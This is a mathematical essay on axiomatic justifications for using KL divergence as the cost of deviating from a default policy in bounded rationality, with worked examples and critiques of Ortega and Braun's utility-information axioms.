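# Axiomatic justifications for KL divergence as the cost of deviating from a default policy

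## The default policy, the penalty and the question of why it should be KL

Classical decision theory describes an agent that takes the action with the highest expected utility, however much effort it takes to find that action. Theories of bounded rationality account for this effort by modeling decision-makers with limited time, memory, attention or computing power. One family of them, information-theoretic bounded rationality, treats deliberation as a shift from the agent's initial probabilities of taking each action to new ones, with a penalty that grows with the size of the shift.

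Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, illustrate the problem with an antelope that has to choose which way to flee when a predator appears. If it compared every possible path, the predator would kill it before it finished. In the time it has, it can only improve a little on what it was already inclined to do.

An agent's default policy, π0, is the distribution over actions it would follow with no effort, and its chosen policy, π, is the distribution it ends up with after deliberation. The default depends on the application. For a person, it may be habit. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), which concerns a learner that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, it is a known "reference policy". Similarly, in Mattsson and Weibull's *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*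 (2000), the decision-maker has to make an effort to avoid mistakes when carrying out a choice, and this effort reduces its utility.

The usual measure of the move from π0 to π is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π0(a)).

The sum runs over the actions a, and the logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat (one bit is about 0.693 nats). The divergence is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise. An agent that pays for deviation in this currency maximizes the free-energy objective

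F(π) = Σ π(a)U(a) − (1/β) KL(π‖π0),

where U(a) is the utility of action a. The positive number β, the inverse temperature, converts nats into units of utility. A large β makes deviation cheap. Conventions differ here: *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), a paper on training language models, puts its β in front of the KL term, so that it corresponds to 1/β above.

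The vocabulary comes from thermodynamics, where a physical system at a fixed temperature minimizes an expression of the same form, with −U as its energy. Bhandari (2026) notes in *Choice at Finite Capacity* that only the mathematics is borrowed, and that the agent need not have a literal temperature.

One objection is that an agent without the resources to maximize U can hardly maximize F, which looks like a harder problem. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) raises this objection against models in which an agent reasons about the resources its own reasoning uses, because that second layer of reasoning uses resources too, which starts a regress. In the paper's own account, the agent just tries to maximize utility and runs out of resources at some unpredictable point. An outside observer can then describe the policy it had reached as the best trade-off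 between utility and a cost. On this reading, F describes the result of deliberation, and the agent never has to compute a KL divergence.

### The exponential tilt

Suppose that π0 gives every action a positive probability. To maximize F subject to the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, add the term λ(Σ π(a) − 1), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

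U(a) − (1/β)[log(π(a)/π0(a)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Solving for the logarithm gives log(π(a)/π0(a)) = βU(a) + βλ − 1. The last two terms are the same for every action, so they only fix the normalization, and

π(a) = π0(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(a) exp(βU(a)).

This policy is the exponential tilt of π0. It multiplies each action's default probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's utility, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

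The derivative condition alone does not show that the tilt is the best policy overall. An identity that appears in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) does. Write τ for the tilt. From the formula for τ, log(π/π0) equals log(π/τ) + βU − log Z for any policy π. Putting this into F makes the utility terms cancel:

F(π) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π‖τ).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is a penalty that is zero only at π = τ. So the tilt τ is the unique maximizer, and any other policy has a lower objective value, by its KL divergence from the tilt divided by β.

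The maximum, (1/β) log Z, is the certainty equivalent of the decision problem. The agent would be indifferent between facing the problem and receiving a guaranteed outcome with this utility. As β→0, the tilt returns to π0, which is pure habit, and the certainty equivalent falls to the default's expected utility, Σ π0(a)U(a). As β→∞, the tilt concentrates on the best action (tied actions share the probability in proportion to π0), as in classical maximization, and the certainty equivalent rises to the maximum of U.

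The same policies maximize expected utility under the hard constraint KL(π‖π0) ≤ R, with the penalty weight 1/β as the constraint's multiplier. In stating this equivalence, Bhandari writes that the amount of information used falls as β rises. This must be a slip, because raising β lowers the penalty on deviation and so allows more of it.

Researchers in several fields found this solution, often without knowing of one another's work. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory, where Todorov introduced KL control costs in 2007, after Kappen obtained related results in 2005. The paper then turns to the fine-tuning of language models, which it presents as largely a rediscovery. When π0 is uniform over n actions, KL(π‖π0) equals log n minus the Shannon entropy of π, so the penalty becomes a bonus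 for randomness. The tilt then becomes the softmax rule, with probabilities proportional to exp(βU).

### A three-action example

Take three actions with default policy π0 = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), utilities U = (0, 1, 2) and β = 1. The agent's habits run against its interests, since the worst action is the most likely one. The unnormalized weights are 0.5, 0.3e ≈ 0.815 and 0.2e² ≈ 1.478, which sum to Z ≈ 2.793. Dividing by Z gives

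π ≈ (0.179, 0.292, 0.529).

Expected utility rises from 0.700 under the default to 1.350. The KL divergence from the default is 0.323 nats, so at β = 1 the penalty is 0.323 units of utility. Subtracting it leaves a certainty equivalent of log 2.793 ≈ 1.027. Deliberation therefore gives the agent a net gain of 0.327 over the default.

An agent that always took the third action would have an expected utility of 2, but the KL penalty would be log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.609, leaving 0.391, which is less than it would get by following the default policy. Raising β to 5 makes the optimal policy choose the third action with probability of about 0.990 and gives a certainty equivalent of 1.680. Lowering β to 0.1 gives the policy (0.465, 0.308, 0.227), which is very close to the default, and a certainty equivalent of 0.731.

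### Other ways to price the same move

None of this explains why the penalty should be KL. The closed-form solution is convenient for whoever analyses the agent, but that is a poor reason to attribute the penalty to the agent. Other penalties also serve the same basic purpose. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki study agents that maximize expected utility minus a convex function of each choice probability. This class includes many penalties besides the entropic one. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that any convex penalty yields a usable version of the equation that links the value of one state to the values of the next.

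KL also has awkward features, and *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) lists two. The divergence is infinite if π gives any probability to an action that π0 rules out, even if the two policies are otherwise similar. It also doesn't depend on how close the actions are to one another. If an agent drives at 50 by default, and speeds of 51 and 90 have the same small default probability, the penalty for switching to either is the same.

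The main alternatives all use the ratio π(a)/π0(a), the factor by which deliberation raises or lowers the probability of an action. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio under the chosen policy. In coding terms, it is the average extra message length from recording actions drawn from π in a code designed for π0 instead of π.

The Rényi divergence of order α, for positive α other than 1, is

(1/(α−1)) log Σ π(a)^α π0(a)^(1−α).

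Rényi divergence measures the same separation on a logarithmic scale. The higher its order α, the more the result depends on the actions whose probability has risen by the largest factor. As α tends to 1 it becomes KL, and as α tends to infinity it becomes the logarithm of that largest factor. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) show in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that it never decreases as α rises.

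The Tsallis relative entropy of order α uses the same sum without the logarithm:

(1/(α−1)) [Σ π(a)^α π0(a)^(1−α) − 1].

It measures how far the average under the default policy of the ratios, each raised to the power α, is from 1. For two different policies, it is larger than the Rényi divergence of the same order when α is above 1 and smaller when α is below 1, and the gap widens as the policies move apart. At order 2 it is the chi-squared divergence, and its limit at order 1 is again KL. For a fixed order, either divergence can be calculated from the other.

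The f-divergences are the broadest of these families. Each one has the form Σ π0(a) f(π(a)/π0(a)), where f is convex and f(1) = 0. This is the average, under the default policy, of a penalty on each probability ratio. Setting f(t) = t log t gives KL, and f(t) = (t^α − 1)/(α − 1) gives Tsallis. Total variation distance uses f(t) = |t − 1|/2 and equals the amount of probability moved between actions. Rényi divergences are not f-divergences, but each is an increasing function of one.

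These measures can assign considerably different penalties to the same move. The table shows the penalties for two moves away from π0 in the example, one to the exponential tilt and one to the policy that always takes the third action.

| Divergence from π0 | To the tilt (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | To always taking action 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.329 | 0.800 |
| Tsallis, order 1/2 | 0.159 | 1.106 |
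| Rényi, order 1/2 | 0.166 | 1.609 |
| KL | 0.323 | 1.609 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.558 | 1.609 |
| Tsallis, order 2 (chi-squared) | 0.748 | 4.000 |

The value 1.609 repeats because always taking action 3 amounts to conditioning the default policy on that action. Van Erven and Harremoës show that for a conditioned distribution every Rényi order gives minus the log of the probability of the event, here −log 0.2. The orders give different values only when the new policy scales the probabilities of the actions it keeps by unequal factors. Because the penalties differ for such policies, an agent will generally settle on a different policy under each one.

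### What an axiomatic characterization proves

One way to argue for KL is to list properties that any sensible cost should have and prove that only KL has them. Such a theorem is called an axiomatic characterization. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) gives a clear example for functions that assign a number to each pair of distributions. It proves that such a function equals c times KL, for some real number c, if and only if it meets four conditions. The function must be measurable in its second argument (a mild regularity condition), stay the same when the outcomes are relabelled, and be zero when the two distributions are identical. It must also obey a chain rule, under which the cost of a two-stage choice is the cost of the first stage plus the average cost of the second.

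It is easy to check one half of that equivalence, that KL has the four properties. The argument depends on the other half, that no rival has all four, which excludes even formulas nobody has written down yet. Csiszár (2008), in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures*, considers it a real benefit of such work that it can prove that no new measure with certain desirable properties exists.

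The result depends on the exact conditions, and a small change to them can admit divergences other than KL. Suppose we replace the chain rule with a weaker condition, additivity over independent choices, and also require the data-processing inequality, under which passing both policies through the same noisy or coarsening map cannot increase the divergence between them. In *All you need is log*, Balsubramani (2026) identifies the divergences that still qualify as positive mixtures of Rényi divergences, taken in either direction. These include KL, but the conditions no longer single it out. If we drop additivity as well, the f-divergences also qualify.

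A characterization cannot show that its conditions are the right ones for a given agent. Pitis, whose theorem singles out the softmax rule, says that his central axiom fails when actions are similar or correlated. He offers his axioms as advice to designers, whereas the psychologist Duncan Luce, who introduced the original version of the central axiom in 1959, was modelling human choice. Evidence against one use need not count against the other, since a condition that is false of people can still be reasonable to build into a machine. Csiszár quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as saying that his own axioms for entropy were "in no way necessary for the theory", and that the real justification lay in what the quantity could do. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) also separates these two kinds of support, presenting the axioms alongside Stein's lemma, a theorem in which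 relative entropy is the rate at which errors die away in a statistical test.

The axioms apply to five kinds of object. Ortega and Braun start from events and ask what it costs to move from one state of information to a more specific one. The theorem in *Entropy and Diversity* concerns divergences themselves. Csiszár surveys axioms on inference rules, which take a prior guess and a set of constraints and return one distribution that satisfies them. Four conditions force the rule to return the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the guess. Fudenberg and colleagues put conditions on choice probabilities, which an observer can in principle record. Pitis also puts conditions on choice probabilities, and adds conditions on the value of a decision problem by asking how much an agent loses when an option disappears. Accepting an axiom about one of these objects does not commit someone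 to axioms about the others; for example, a condition on how beliefs should change implies nothing about the cost of effort.

No characterization fixes β. Ortega and Braun leave it as an undetermined real parameter, Pitis proves only that some β > 0 exists, and the results Csiszár surveys characterize divergences only up to a constant factor. Conditions such as the chain rule cannot fix β because if a cost satisfies them, so does twice that cost. The constant has no effect on inference rules, because the distribution that minimizes a divergence also minimizes any positive multiple of it.

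Someone who knows π0 and sees the choice frequencies can infer β times the differences in utility, but not β alone. In the three-action example, the ratio of the third action's frequency to the first's is e² times the ratio under π0, so β times their difference in utility is 2. The frequencies would be the same if every utility were doubled and β halved. To separate β from utility, the observer must get the scale of utility from another source.

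## Utility as the logarithm of probability

To infer an agent's utilities from its choices, an observer also has to know the default policy, but the earliest axioms in this line of work do not use one. In *A conversion between utility and information*, Ortega and Braun (2009) consider an observer watching a system that has no visible reward signal. Some of the system's possible histories are more probable than others, and the observer may explain this by saying that the system finds the more probable ones more desirable. Its probabilities then reflect its preferences, and the remaining task is to find the formula that converts one into the other.

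### From three axioms to a logarithm

The axioms reached their best-known form a year later, when Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, made them the basis of a theory of limited agents. An event is a set of possible outcomes. P(A|B) is the probability of A given B, U(A|B) is how desirable A is given B, and A∩B is the event that both happen. For all events A, B, C and D:

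1. U(A|B) is a real number.
2. U(A∩B|C) = U(A|C) + U(B|A∩C) − c, for some constant c.
3. U(A|B) > U(C|D) exactly when P(A|B) > P(C|D).

The example given for the second axiom is breakfast. The utility of coffee and a croissant is the utility of the coffee plus the utility of the croissant given the coffee, minus the constant. Two coffees need not be worth twice as much as one, because the second adds its utility given the first. The constant is included because only differences in utility matter, which makes the zero point of the scale arbitrary.

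Only one kind of formula satisfies all three axioms:

U(A|B) = k log P(A|B) + c, with k > 0.

The proof begins with the third axiom, which implies that neither of two equally probable conditional events can have higher utility than the other. Their utilities are therefore equal, so utility depends only on probability, and U(A|B) = f(P(A|B)) for some strictly increasing function f.

Now take any two numbers p and q above 0 and no greater than 1, and a system with events such that P(A|C) = p and P(B|A∩C) = q. By the product rule of probability, P(A∩B|C) = pq, and the second axiom becomes

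f(pq) = f(p) + f(q) − c.

Setting p = q = 1 gives f(1) = c, so the constant is the utility of an event that is certain to happen. Subtract it by writing g(p) = f(p) − c, which leaves g(pq) = g(p) + g(q). Then substitute p = e^(−x) and write h(x) for g(e^(−x)). The result is Cauchy's functional equation:

h(x + y) = h(x) + h(y), for all x, y ≥ 0.

Repeated addition gives h(nx) = n·h(x) for whole numbers n, and therefore h(r) = r·h(1) for every positive fraction r. For irrational x, we use monotonicity to rule out the equation's discontinuous solutions. Because f is increasing, h is decreasing, and because h(0) = 0, h(1) is negative. If r and s are fractions with r < x < s, then h(x) lies between s·h(1) and r·h(1). Letting r and s approach x gives h(x) = x·h(1). Setting k = −h(1) and x = −log p gives g(p) = k log p. Conversely, this formula satisfies the axioms because the logarithm of a product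 is the sum of the logarithms.

Ortega and Braun prove the same theorem with an argument adapted from Shannon, which compares powers of p with powers of q. The printed inequalities are reversed, since powers of a number below 1 shrink as the exponent grows. For large n, the correct m satisfies q^(m+1) < p^n ≤ q^m. Then log p/log q and g(p)/g(q) lie in the same interval of width 1/n, so the theorem still holds.

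The theorem has to exclude impossible events, because their utility would be minus infinity, which is not a real number. A single system may also have too few events to fix the formula. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, every conditional probability that one toss can produce is 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1, and the second axiom does not restrict the utilities assigned to 0.3 and 0.7. With c = 0, utilities of −1 for heads and −100 for tails satisfy all three axioms. To get the logarithm, Ortega and Braun require one function f to work for every probability space, and their 2009 version assumes a dense supply of events. So the formula comes more from requiring all systems to convert probability to utility in the same way than from what a particular agent wants.

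### Probable events as desired events

With k = 1 and c = 0, an agent that chooses among three actions with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has utilities of −0.693, −1.204 and −1.609. The certain event has the maximum utility, 0. In his doctoral thesis, *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, Ortega (2010) accepts that every new event therefore lowers utility or leaves it unchanged. He explains that a system that has to act favours the outcomes that lower it least. He also warns that this is not the utility of ordinary decision theory.

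The thesis limits this interpretation to "free" systems, which choose the probabilities of the events they generate. Ortega justifies the restriction with the example of a lottery, where losing is far more probable than winning, but we would not conclude that the player prefers to lose.

This restriction excludes much of what the 2009 paper covered. In that paper, Ortega and Braun apply the formula to everything that passes between an agent and its environment, including observations, and find that the expected utility of a random process is minus its entropy per step. A fair coin therefore has a lower expected utility (−0.693 per toss) than a coin that lands heads nine times in ten (−0.325). They also simulate matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and their players learn to play at random. Suppose instead that the first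 player, who needs a match, always shows heads, that the second always shows tails, and that each predicts the other perfectly. By the paper's formulas, both have an expected reward of 0, the highest possible, because the quantity measures how predictable the interaction is. Yet the first player loses every round.

Limiting the formula to freely chosen events avoids the conclusion that the first player wanted to lose. The limited formula still implies that the player wanted to show heads, when the cause may have been habit. People do many things frequently because they are easy or familiar, and some things frequently by mistake.

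### Conjugate pairs and free utility

Ortega and Braun call a probability distribution and a utility function conjugate when the logarithmic formula links them. The conversion works in both directions. Solving it for P gives

P(A|B) = exp((U(A|B) − c)/k),

and for single outcomes this is the Boltzmann distribution with temperature k.

Someone who starts from desirabilities can therefore find a matching distribution. The 2009 method multiplies the desirabilities by a positive number, then shifts them all by the same amount so that their exponentials sum to one. For desirabilities of 0, 1 and 2, a multiplier of 1 gives probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, and a multiplier of 0.5 gives 0.186, 0.307 and 0.506. Both distributions preserve the order of the desirabilities, and the axioms do not determine the multiplier. The same freedom of scale leaves β open in the free-energy objective.

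The 2010 paper also contains a variational theorem, meaning that it describes the conjugate distribution as the one that maximizes some quantity. For any distribution Q over outcomes x, the "free utility" is

J(Q) = Σ Q(x)U(x) − k Σ Q(x) log Q(x),

which is the expected utility plus k times the entropy of Q. If P and U are conjugate, then J(Q) is at most U(Ω), the utility of the certain event, and only Q = P reaches it. Ortega and Braun prove this with Jensen's inequality, but the substitution that worked for the free-energy objective is quicker. Putting U(x) = k log P(x) + c into J gives

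J(Q) = c − k KL(Q‖P),

which is largest only when Q = P.

Without the entropy term, the three-action agent's policy of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) would not be optimal. Its average utility is −1.030, and always taking the first action would raise this to −0.693. Adding the entropy brings the total for the agent's policy to 0, the maximum.

The theorem is not evidence that a system has goals. Every distribution that gives each outcome a positive probability has a conjugate utility, so every system with such a distribution maximizes some free utility, whether it is a chess player or a loaded die. The theorem recovers the same behaviour that was used to define the utility.

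### The same axioms for the cost of a change

In the next version, Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, state the axioms for gains in utility, following the thesis. The gain from A given B is

u(A|B) = U(A∩B) − U(B).

When gains are defined as differences in utility, additivity holds for any function U. The gain from A∩B given C is U(A∩B∩C) − U(C), which always equals the gain from A given C, U(A∩C) − U(C), plus the gain from B given A∩C, U(A∩B∩C) − U(A∩C). Additivity therefore doesn't restrict U, and the only restriction comes from assuming that the gain is an increasing function of probability alone. The 2011 paper also has an axiom for adversaries, which reverses the ordering and makes k negative, so an opponent gives the most probability to what the decision-maker likes least.

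A year later the subject changed. In the paper that opens with the antelope and the predator, Ortega and Braun no longer ask how desirable an event is. They ask what it costs to move from one state of information to a narrower one. Write ρ(A|B) for the cost of going from knowing B to knowing both A and B, in money, time or any other measure of effort. The axioms are the old ones with a new subject. The cost is a real-valued function of P(A|B), it adds up over successive steps, and (for positive β) reaching a less probable state costs more. The same proof, with the sign reversed, gives

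ρ(A|B) = −(1/β) log P(A|B).

With β = 1 and default probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), ruling out the first action costs −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693. Then choosing the third action over the second costs −log 0.4 ≈ 0.916. The total is 1.609, the same as the cost of choosing the third action directly, −log 0.2.

Ortega and Braun acknowledge that the logarithmic link is well known in information theory and can be derived in many ways. They compare it to coding, where frequent messages get short codewords and rare ones get long ones. They describe their contribution as deriving the link purely from postulates about costs.

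Under the cost axioms, we can no longer infer how much an agent desires an action from how probable it is. A probable action is one that the agent can reach at low cost, and even the most probable action can be the worst. Under the 2010 axioms, the most probable action is the most desired by definition. Utility now enters separately, as a gain or loss that the agent faces, and the cost axioms place no condition on it. They determine the cost of reaching an event, and deriving a KL divergence between two policies from that cost takes a further step.

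The proof works equally well whether utility is interpreted as desire or as effort, so it is not a reason to believe either interpretation. Ortega and Braun support the cost interpretation mainly with an argument from physics, based on the work needed to compress a gas.

Their physical examples also conflict with the first cost axiom, which makes cost a function of probability alone. They point out that a coin, a door and a train can each store one bit, but setting the train takes more work than setting the coin, so they give each device its own conversion factor. If an agent handles both a coin and a train, getting the coin to show heads and getting the train to face north may each have a prior probability of one half, yet the costs differ. The axiom could hold for an agent whose operations are all of one kind, such as drawing samples that each take the same effort, but it doesn't hold for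 effort in general.

### Desirability that does not follow probability

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory that also assigns a value to every event, and it makes a good test of the 2010 axioms because it shares one of them. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, presents its main rule as an average. If A and B cannot both happen, the desirability V of "A or B" is

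V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Bradley defines the desirability of B given A as V(A∩B) − V(A) + V(⊤), where ⊤ is the certain event. Rearranging this gives

V(A∩B) = V(A) + V(B|A) − V(⊤),

which is Ortega and Braun's second axiom with V(⊤) as the constant. Learning that two things are true amounts to learning one and then the other, so the value of the pair divides naturally into two parts. But no logarithm follows. In Jeffrey's theory two equally probable events can have very different desirabilities. If someone has bet on heads, heads is good news and tails is bad news, even though the coin is fair. Under the log rule the two sides must have the same utility.

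The theories also assign different values to doing one action "or" another. The table compares them for the three-action agent, using k = 1 and c = 0 for the log rule and desirabilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the separate actions in Jeffrey's theory.

| Event | Probability | Log-rule utility | Jeffrey desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0.3 | −1.204 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 0.2 | −1.609 | 2 |
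| Action 2 or 3 | 0.5 | −0.693 | 1.4 |
| Any action | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

Jeffrey's value for "action 2 or 3" is (0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2)/0.5 = 1.4, which lies between the values of the two actions. The log rule gives −0.693, which is higher than the utility it gives either action alone. It also gives "action 2 or 3" the same utility as action 1, because both have probability 0.5, while their values differ by 1.4 in Jeffrey's theory.

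In general, the log rule equals Jeffrey's average plus k times the entropy over which event occurs. For actions 2 and 3, averaging the log utilities by Jeffrey's rule gives −1.366. The log rule gives a value 0.673 higher, which is the entropy of the 60:40 split between the two actions. Ortega's thesis gives an equivalent rule, in which the exponentials of the scaled utilities add.

Bradley defends averaging by arguing that a prospect at best comes true in the way the agent likes most, so it cannot be better than that. This seems right for desire. If someone dreads being burgled on Monday and dreads being burgled on Tuesday, being burgled on one day or the other is no better than the less dreaded of the two. But the log rule ranks it above both because it is more probable. The third axiom is enough to produce this conflict without the logarithm. If A and B are both possible, "A or B" is more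 probable than either, so the axiom must rank it above them.

One could reply that the victim does not choose a burglary. For events an agent does choose, "action 2 or 3" might mean that both actions are available, and having a choice can be worth something. But having both available is normally worth no more than the better of the two unless the agent values choice for its own sake, and the 2010 axioms give no reason why it should.

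The same feature is unremarkable in a measure of cost. Settling on "action 2 or 3" leaves part of the decision open, so it should cost less than settling on either one. If action 3 comes in two equally likely variants, the log rule gives each a utility of −2.303, down from −1.609 for the action as a whole. It would be strange for an action to become less desirable because someone described it in more detail, but much less strange for specifying more detail to take more effort. The comparison with Jeffrey therefore counts against the logarithm as a measure of what an agent wants, but does little to undermine its later use as a measure of cost.

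### Reading utility off behaviour in order to prescribe it

Another objection to the 2010 axioms is that they are circular. A theory that advises an agent needs a standard independent of the agent's conduct. If utility is the logarithm of how often the agent does something, then advising the agent to maximize free utility amounts to advising it to carry on as before.

Ortega and Braun have a good reply, which is that their theory of choice involves two utilities. The utility conjugate to the agent's existing behaviour, U_i, does come from that behaviour. The target utility U* is given separately, and in the thesis it is Ortega's designer who supplies it, as the purpose for which the system is to be changed. The two are added, and the new policy is the distribution conjugate to the sum. For the three-action agent,

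U_i = (−0.693, −1.204, −1.609) and U* = (0, 1, 2),

so the sum is (−0.693, −0.204, 0.391). Taking exponentials and normalizing gives (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), the same exponential tilt that this agent reached under the KL penalty at β = 1. The agent gets advice that it could not have read off its own habits, because U* did not come from them.

This answers the objection, but the axioms now apply only to U_i, the part that records where the agent started, and not to the utility that guides the change. If U_i is a real preference, the final policy is a compromise between two sets of preferences, and the agent gives up something it enjoys when it leaves its habits. That is a different theory from one in which changing a policy takes effort. The cost version resolves this by treating the same term, with its sign reversed, as a cost from the beginning.

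The original reading also fails when an observer applies it to the new policy. Someone who saw only the final probabilities and took their logarithms would conclude that action 2 is better than action 1 by 0.489, and action 3 better than action 2 by 0.595. The true gaps in the target utility are both 1. The observer's figures differ because the final probabilities reflect the default policy as well as the target utility.

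Another response to the circularity is to treat the free energy as an outside observer's description of interrupted planning rather than a prescription, as *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) does. The circularity is harmless in a description, since the observer is only restating the same behaviour in other terms. But Ortega and Braun called their principle "a normative criterion" in 2011, and they need the separate target to justify that claim.

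Active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that perception and action both serve to reduce surprise. Many of its models still set the utility of an outcome equal to the logarithm of its prior probability. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) objects that a person born into poverty may find it highly probable that they will lack basic goods, which does not make the lack desirable. The usual reply is that ancestors who spent much of their time in bad states left fewer descendants, so evolution has equipped us to believe that such states are improbable. This reply keeps the equation but reinterprets its probabilities as inherited expectations, which need not be evident from the person's circumstances or conduct.

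Active inference also lacks the separation on which Ortega and Braun's reply depends. As *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) explains, bounded rationality starts from an external utility function and can adjust the prior policy independently, while active inference merges utility and prior into a single desired distribution. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) explains that the modeller therefore has to specify how often each outcome should ideally occur. This differs from an ordinary preference, because someone who likes one outcome better than another will usually want it every time, not the seven times in ten that a 70:30 desired distribution specifies. The two approaches can still be compared by using the exponential tilt to turn a utility function into a distribution, but *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*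 (2025) finds that the result need not match the prior preferences that active inference assumes. Allowing each agent its own utility function could remove the mismatch, though the paper notes that this seems hard to reconcile with the physicalist philosophy behind active inference.

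## From the cost of an event to the KL divergence between policies

Under the event axioms, reaching an event A costs −(1/β) log P(A). A policy is a distribution over actions, so its cost must be defined separately. This is easy if the agent in the running example only rules out the first action. Its policy is then (0, 0.6, 0.4), whose KL divergence from the default equals the cost of the event, 0.693 at β = 1.

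The exponential tilt, (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), is harder because it keeps all three actions but changes their probabilities by different factors, which conditioning on a set of actions never does. Between 2010 and 2013, Ortega and Braun handled this by comparing the free energies of two systems. In 2015, Ortega and colleagues enlarged the sample space so that deliberation became an event with a probability.

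### The difference between two free energies

The comparison starts from the utility conjugate to the default policy, U_i(x) = (1/β) log π0(x) + c. Ortega and Braun add the target utility U to it. For any policy π, the free utility of the sum is

J_f(π) = Σ π(x)[U_i(x) + U(x)] − (1/β) Σ π(x) log π(x).

Now substitute the formula for U_i. The constant c comes out of the sum, because the probabilities add to one, and the two logarithms combine:

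J_f(π) = Σ π(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π0(x)) + c.

Before the target arrived, the default policy had the highest free utility, which was J_i = c. Subtracting it leaves

J_f(π) − J_i = Σ π(x)U(x) − (1/β) KL(π‖π0),

which is the free-energy objective. In the example, with β = 1 and c = 0, the difference at the tilt is 1.350 − 0.323 = 1.027. The KL divergence has two sources here. The entropy in the free utility supplies log π, and the conjugate utility supplies log π0.

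In the 2012 version, Ortega and Braun work with costs. They give each event a "cost potential" φ, defined so that the cost of moving from one event to a narrower one is the difference in their potentials. A gain U lowers the potentials from φ0 to φ0 − U, so the calculation is the same with the signs reversed. If the certain event starts at potential 0, the minimum free energy in the example falls from 0 to −1.027.

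The corollary for the optimal policy in the 2012 preprint mistakenly divides by Σ exp(βU), leaving out π0. In the example, this sum is 1 + e + e² ≈ 11.107, so the three probabilities would add up to only 0.251. The correct normalizer is Z = Σ π0(x) exp(βU(x)) ≈ 2.793, which the preprint uses a few pages later.

The algebra is otherwise sound, but it depends on several assumptions that the event axioms do not supply. The first is that the agent adds U to U_i. Addition sensibly leaves the default unchanged when the target U is zero, but so do other rules. One such rule multiplies each default probability by 1 + βU and rescales, which in the example gives (0.294, 0.353, 0.353) instead of the tilt.

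Ortega and Braun also import the free utility from statistical physics, where the Boltzmann distribution is known to optimize it. But we can't infer an objective just from knowing which policy is optimal. Ortega and colleagues themselves note in a footnote that, for any policy, someone can construct an objective that the policy optimizes. For instance, the tilt also minimizes the sum of squared differences between a policy and the tilt.

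The cost must be KL/β, up to a constant, if we also assume that the agent maximizes expected utility minus a smooth cost that does not depend on U, and that its policy is the tilt for every possible U. Any policy that gives every action positive probability is the tilt for some utility function, and the optimality condition then fixes the slope of the cost at that policy. Two costs with the same slope everywhere differ only by a constant, which is zero if the default has zero cost. This argument is valid, but anyone who prefers a different penalty would reject the assumption that the agent follows the tilt.

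The KL term also has the wrong sign to be an increase in cost in the sense of the axioms. Ortega and Braun try to connect the KL term to that cost by writing the free-energy difference as E[U] − E[R], where R(x) is the "extra" cost of reaching action x under the new policy compared with the old one. But by their theorem, the cost of reaching an action is minus the log of its probability, divided by β. In the example, the costs of the three actions change from (0.693, 1.204, 1.609) to (1.720, 1.231, 0.637), and the average change under the new policy is −0.323. KL/β is therefore the average decrease in the cost of reaching an action.

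It may still be reasonable to assign a cost to changing the probabilities. Someone who practises a piano piece, for example, puts in effort now so that the right notes come easily later. But the axioms only cover the cost of reaching events under fixed probabilities.

The appeal to physics does not settle the matter either. In the long version of their 2011 paper, Ortega and Braun describe the free-energy difference as the work needed to change the system's state, and in the short version they treat work as a proxy for resource costs. But in the example the whole difference is 1.027, and the KL term is only 0.323. By 2012 the same difference is still identified with work, but it is now the certainty equivalent, which is what the decision is *worth* to the agent. The KL term now corresponds to heat, the part of the energy that can't be extracted as work.

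In their 2012 preprint, Ortega and Braun wrote that their main contribution was to "axiomatically derive and interpret" the free energy. In the abstract of the 2013 published version, they wrote only that they "re-interpret" free-energy differences. The later wording seems more accurate to me.

### Deliberation as an event

The conditioning argument stays closer to the axioms because it assigns a cost to a real event. Ortega and colleagues introduced it, and Ortega (2024) restates it in a short technical note, *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?* Here the sample space includes everything that might happen while the agent thinks, as well as the action it takes. Thinking amounts to conditioning on an event d, which changes the probability of action x from π0(x) to P(x|d) = π(x). By the axioms, the cost of thinking is −(1/β) log P(d).

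The product rule gives the probability that x and d both happen in two ways:

π(x)P(d) = π0(x)P(d|x).

Solve this for P(d), take logarithms and multiply by −1/β. For every action that the new policy might take,

−(1/β) log P(d) = −(1/β) log P(d|x) + (1/β) log(π(x)/π0(x)).

The left side is the same for every action. Averaging both sides under π therefore leaves it unchanged, and

−(1/β) log P(d) = Σ π(x)[−(1/β) log P(d|x)] + (1/β) KL(π‖π0).

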